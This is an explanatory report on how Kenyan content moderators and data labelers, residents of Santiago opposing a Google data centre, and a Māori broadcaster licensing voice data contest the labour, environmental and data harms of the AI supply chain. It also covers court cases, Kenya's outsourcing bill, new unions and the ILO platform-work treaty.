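The petitioners want Facebook to limit the spread of viral hate and to hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages and cultures. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court took the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. The moderators' workplace thus allowed people in another country to sue in Kenya.

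Sama stopped that work three months after the filing, according to Meta. Someone who sued today might not be able to use the same argument. The reasoning in Motaung's case could remain usable for longer, since Meta still has users and advertisers in Kenya even without a moderation office. The Ethiopian case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, nearly four years after it began, for a hearing on whether the petitioners could add new evidence.

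### What it costs to sue

The moderators came from several African countries, and many depended on work permits. Sonia Kgomo, one of the petitioners, told Hendrix in late 2023 that they had gone eight months without the pay the court had ordered. Most of their permits had expired, and many of the moderators probably couldn't afford a flight home.

James Oyange Odhiambo, who had moderated TikTok videos for another contractor and then became a union organiser, found a new job within a month of leaving. He soon gave it up because of flashbacks and insomnia. He said employers who looked up the organisers online would treat them as troublemakers. Mathenge lost his contract after complaining to Sama's management about the lack of support for his team.

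These accounts come from people in a dispute with their former employers, but they show why a legal right may be of little use to a worker without savings. Motaung and the 183 moderators had help from a Kenyan law firm and Foxglove, a British nonprofit. A fund that covered rent and medical care during a case would also help, because a company gains from delay when the people suing it run out of money.

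### The bill that followed the lawsuits

Two months after the appeal ruling, Kenya's government proposed a law that would make outsourcing firms responsible for claims by their employees. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, concludes in *Kenya* that under this law workers could still sue Sama but not Meta. In December 2024, President William Ruto told a public meeting that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. He assured the company's representative that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter."

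Ruto also said, wrongly, that the law had already changed. *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that the bill was still at its second reading in the National Assembly in July 2026. Thirty-six digital workers had tried to stop it, arguing that the Senate had passed it without enough public participation. The High Court dismissed their petition in June because a bill cannot be challenged until it becomes law.

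Supporters describe the bill differently. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, said it would recognise remote and outsourced workers as employees under a law designed for people with a fixed workplace, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Both descriptions can be true. A worker could gain an employment contract with Sama but lose the ability to sue the much richer company that set the working conditions. If Sama closed its Nairobi office, the worker might be unable to collect any money even with a good claim.

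*Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) found that Meta's contractor had taken its problem to the president. Mercy Mutemi, who leads The Oversight Lab and represents the workers, calls this "legislative capture". Meta denies that it lobbied for the bill. A simple amendment would make the outsourcing firm and its client jointly liable whenever the client controls the work. Companies would still have a reason to use local contractors, but they could no longer use them to avoid liability for work they control.

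### Organisations of data workers

Lawsuits mostly deal with past treatment, while a union can also bargain over future pay if the company can't easily replace its members. More than 150 moderators announced the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. Data workers, who label images and check text for AI developers, have their own group, the Data Labelers Association. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reported 339 members in its first week, and WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports 1,100 by June 2026.

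According to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, the association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to label pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day, then work a second job pretending to be a sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress.

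WageIndicator and the association surveyed workers about pay and got 57 complete responses. In the previous month, women had earned an average of about 21,800 shillings from their main employer or platform, and men about 26,100 (roughly $200). After adjusting for hours, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover living costs and work expenses such as power and internet access. The sample is small, and the workers volunteered to answer during mass layoffs, so these percentages may not hold for Kenya's data workers as a whole.

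Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice president, described one platform that offered 30 cents for 1,000 tasks. At ten seconds per task, a worker would need almost three hours to earn it.

The Data Labelers Association has started with a voluntary code of conduct for employers, because changing the law takes time. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that Kenyan ministries and a human rights organisation are helping to write the code, which covers fair pay, sick leave and maternity leave. One outsourcing firm, CloudFactory, has begun to offer three- and six-month contracts on new projects. The association sees this as progress, which shows how insecure the work was before.

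A Kenyan court has also ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). This could help more than a voluntary code, because an employer can't simply drop a collective agreement when it becomes expensive. But someone has to negotiate the agreement first, and the association's 1,100 members are a small share of the workforce, though it says it met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months.

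### A labour treaty that covers data work

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, adopted the first treaty with binding standards for platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) notes that the treaty covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation. The Standard (2026) reported that Kenyan groups, including the Data Labelers Association and the moderators' union, had publicly said during the talks that they hoped for such a treaty.

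Workers have a formal role at the ILO that they lack at the UN Dialogue. Each country sends two delegates for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate has a vote. In most countries, though, the workers' delegate comes from a large, established union, which may know little about data labelling.

Under the treaty, all platform workers, including the self-employed, have the right to organise and to a safe and healthy workplace. Those with an employer must also get at least the applicable minimum wage. If software suspends a worker's account or withholds pay, the worker can ask for a written explanation and a review that involves a person. A labeller whose account is blocked could therefore demand a reason, which many platforms don't give today.

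The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States voted against it, and Argentina, Bangladesh and Chile abstained. Negotiators ran out of time to finish a companion text with detailed guidance. The treaty may apply more clearly to people who pick up tasks on an online platform than to Sama's former staff, who worked in an office for an outsourcing company. Countries will have to specify in national law whether such office work counts as platform work.

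### Google's data centre in Santiago

A data centre needs land, electricity and often water for cooling. It usually also needs a permit, which residents can challenge even if they have no contract with the company. Google's plan for a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, Chile, led to one of the best-known disputes of this kind in Latin America.

Residents formed a group called MOSACAT in 2019 and studied the documents Google had filed for environmental approval. They found that the cooling system could draw 169 litres of water per second, in a region that had been in drought for about a decade. In a non-binding local vote that December, more people opposed the project than supported it. The environmental authority approved it anyway in early 2020.

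At the full rate, the data centre would have used about 14.6 million litres of water a day. That is roughly 180 litres for each of Cerrillos's little over 80,000 residents, about what a city resident might use at home. Actual use would have been lower if the system needed that much water only on hot days. The full-rate figure was large enough to justify the residents' concern, but a widely repeated claim that the data centre would use a thousand times as much water as the whole municipality came from a confusion of units.

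Opponents challenged Google's permit in Santiago's environmental court. In February 2024, the court partly reversed the approval and required a new assessment that considered how climate change would affect groundwater. That September, Google said it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design.

The residents won most of what they wanted on water, but it took about five years, and much of the work was unpaid. The court did not ban the data centre or decide whether the area needed one. Air cooling tends to use more electricity than water cooling, so part of the environmental burden may move from the local water supply to the power grid.

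### Public files and hidden deals

The campaign in Cerrillos depended on documents that anyone could read, but in Uruguay a researcher had to go to court to get the water figures for another planned Google data centre. Without such figures, residents can't show that a company has underestimated its effect on their wells.

Kenya had a similar problem with secrecy in 2026. Atieno and colleagues found at least 12 publicly documented dealings between the state and global technology companies since 2023, including Microsoft's role in agriculture and Amazon's expansion into public infrastructure. Many of the agreements and negotiations remain largely hidden from the public. A village might not learn about a project until construction begins, when the government may already have to compensate the company if it cancels.

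Campaigners are also learning from each other across borders. Digital Futures Lab reports that more than 100 representatives of movements from around the world met in Lusaka, Zambia, in May 2026 to share strategies and discuss how AI supply chains affect Indigenous communities, land and natural resources. Someone from Cerrillos could, for example, show a Zambian group what to look for first in an environmental filing. But using these filings to challenge a project works only where the law requires them and a court is independent enough to overrule the government.

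### A Māori licence for voice recordings

Language communities can set conditions before they hand over data. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 310 hours of labelled speech in ten days with the help of some 2,500 people. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language. UNCTAD does not list New Zealand as part of the Global South, but communities in Africa and Latin America face the same choice about whether to share their data and risk losing control of it.

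Te Hiku wrote its own licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori word for guardianship. Its main terms work roughly as follows:

1. **Guardianship.** Te Hiku looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from. A user gets permission to use them but does not become their owner.
2. **Access on request.** Users have to ask first, so Te Hiku can refuse a company whose plans it dislikes. Under an ordinary open licence, anyone could download the files without saying why.
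3. **Māori values and consent.** Users must respect Māori values and keep to what the speakers agreed to. Someone who read sentences aloud to help children learn the language has not agreed to a commercial voice clone.
4. **Shared benefits.** Any benefit from the data must go back to Māori people. This might mean money, free software or training, and the parties have to settle the details.

The second term provides much of the protection, because a community can enforce it without a judge. As long as Te Hiku keeps the recordings on its own servers, it can check each request, record who got which files and cut off a user who breaks the rules. The third and fourth terms are harder to enforce, since "values" and "benefits" can mean different things to a broadcaster and a software company. A contract for each project could solve this by naming the permitted product, the payment and the date on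 which the user must delete the files.

If a company broke the contract, Te Hiku could ask a court for damages or an order to stop, but it would need evidence that the company had trained a model on the recordings. Te Hiku could include a few distinctive made-up phrases in the recordings and check whether a model recognises them unusually well, though that would rarely prove the case alone. The contract should also state which country's courts will hear disputes. Meta relied on such a clause in the Ethiopian case, arguing that Facebook's terms sent disputes to American courts.

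A licence can't control data that a company gets elsewhere. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on more than 1,300 hours of audio labelled as Māori and collected from the internet, over four times as much as Te Hiku gathered in those ten days. Data protection law may help individual speakers, because a voice can identify a person, but it generally gives no rights to a language community as a group.

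African researchers have tried another approach with the Nwulite Obodo licence, developed at the University of Pretoria. Users in developing countries get easier terms, while others are expected to share benefits. A student in Lagos could use a dataset without hiring a lawyer. But a large company might apply through a small subsidiary in Nairobi, so the terms have to depend on who controls a user as well as where the office is. Stricter terms could also discourage small developers whose products the community would have welcomed. Researchers who have spent years making African languages available to AI, such as those at Masakhane, have to weigh that loss against the risk of unpaid use.

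### When companies move the work

Kenya's experience supports the objection that pressure drives jobs away. Sama and Meta ended content moderation in Nairobi in early 2023, and SOMO cites a media investigation that found the work had moved to Ghana. Ghanaian moderators may now see the same material with no more protection than the Kenyan moderators had. If so, the lawsuits have moved some of the harm to Ghana.

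A larger loss came in April 2026, when Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended another contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) gives no reason for Meta's decision. Meta may have had other grounds, so these job losses should not all be attributed to lawsuits.

People have more leverage when the work has to happen in a particular place. According to SOMO, Kenyan drivers for Uber and Bolt went on strike from 2019 over pay and commissions. Uber was taking 25% of each fare, and the regulator proposed a limit of 15%. The companies warned that this would put off investors, and the final rules of 2022 set the limit at 18%. Uber went to court to block the rules, the drivers went on strike again, and Uber dropped the case soon afterwards. Under the new limit, an Uber driver would keep 70 shillings more of a 1,000-shilling fare.

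Meta can move the work of moderating Facebook posts from Nairobi to Accra, but Uber needs drivers in Nairobi to carry passengers there. Even so, the drivers' victory was incomplete, because in November 2025 their union accused both companies of still charging more than 18% and planned to sue. Data centres fall in between, since a company can choose another municipality before it builds but can't easily move the building afterwards.

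The best response to relocation is to apply the same rules in more countries. If Kenya, Ghana and Uganda all ratified and enforced the ILO treaty, companies would gain less by moving between them. Courts could also hear claims against the client instead of the contractor, as Kenyan courts have begun to do with Meta. Both solutions are slow, and a treaty that takes effect in five years won't help moderators who lose their jobs this year.

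### Communities that disagree about jobs

Workers don't all want the same thing, and those who need money urgently may prefer a bad contract to none. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, wants better conditions but was also looking for new organisations to create jobs in Kenya after the 2026 layoffs. Frida Mwangi, who chairs a union of gig workers, criticised the government's outsourcing bill for neglecting outsourced staff but still called it "a good bill".

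Construction workers may welcome a data centre that farmers oppose because of its water use. The company should publish how many permanent jobs it expects, since many of the jobs it advertises may end when construction does. Campaigners should also say how many jobs could be lost if the project fails. With both figures, residents could decide whether to refuse the project or accept it with a limit on water use and a promise of local hiring.

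A language community may have the same kind of dispute. Older speakers might want to keep ceremonial songs out of any dataset, while younger ones want phones that can recognize their speech. The people who run the archive could ban the use of the songs and set easier terms for everyday speech. They would still need a fair way to decide who represents the community, especially if many of its members live in cities abroad.

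### Little influence on frontier models

None of these campaigns has much effect on the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models. A judge who awards back pay to moderators can't tell whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. Google's new cooling design in Santiago doesn't limit what the company's models can do, and a licence for Māori speech doesn't stop a developer from training a model on other data.

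Pressure from workers can also improve the conditions for safety work. The people who filter toxic text are among the first to see how a model fails, but a harsh non-disclosure agreement may stop them from telling a regulator. The Data Labelers Association's demand to end such agreements could therefore matter for safety as well as pay. A useful version of this demand would let workers report safety problems to a public body in confidence, while the company kept its ordinary trade secrets.

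Better working conditions could also improve the safety work. A labeller on a 16-hour day will probably miss more dangerous answers than a rested one. A developer that wants reliable labels therefore has its own reason to pay for rest and psychological care, although it may not act on it while cheaper labour is available elsewhere.
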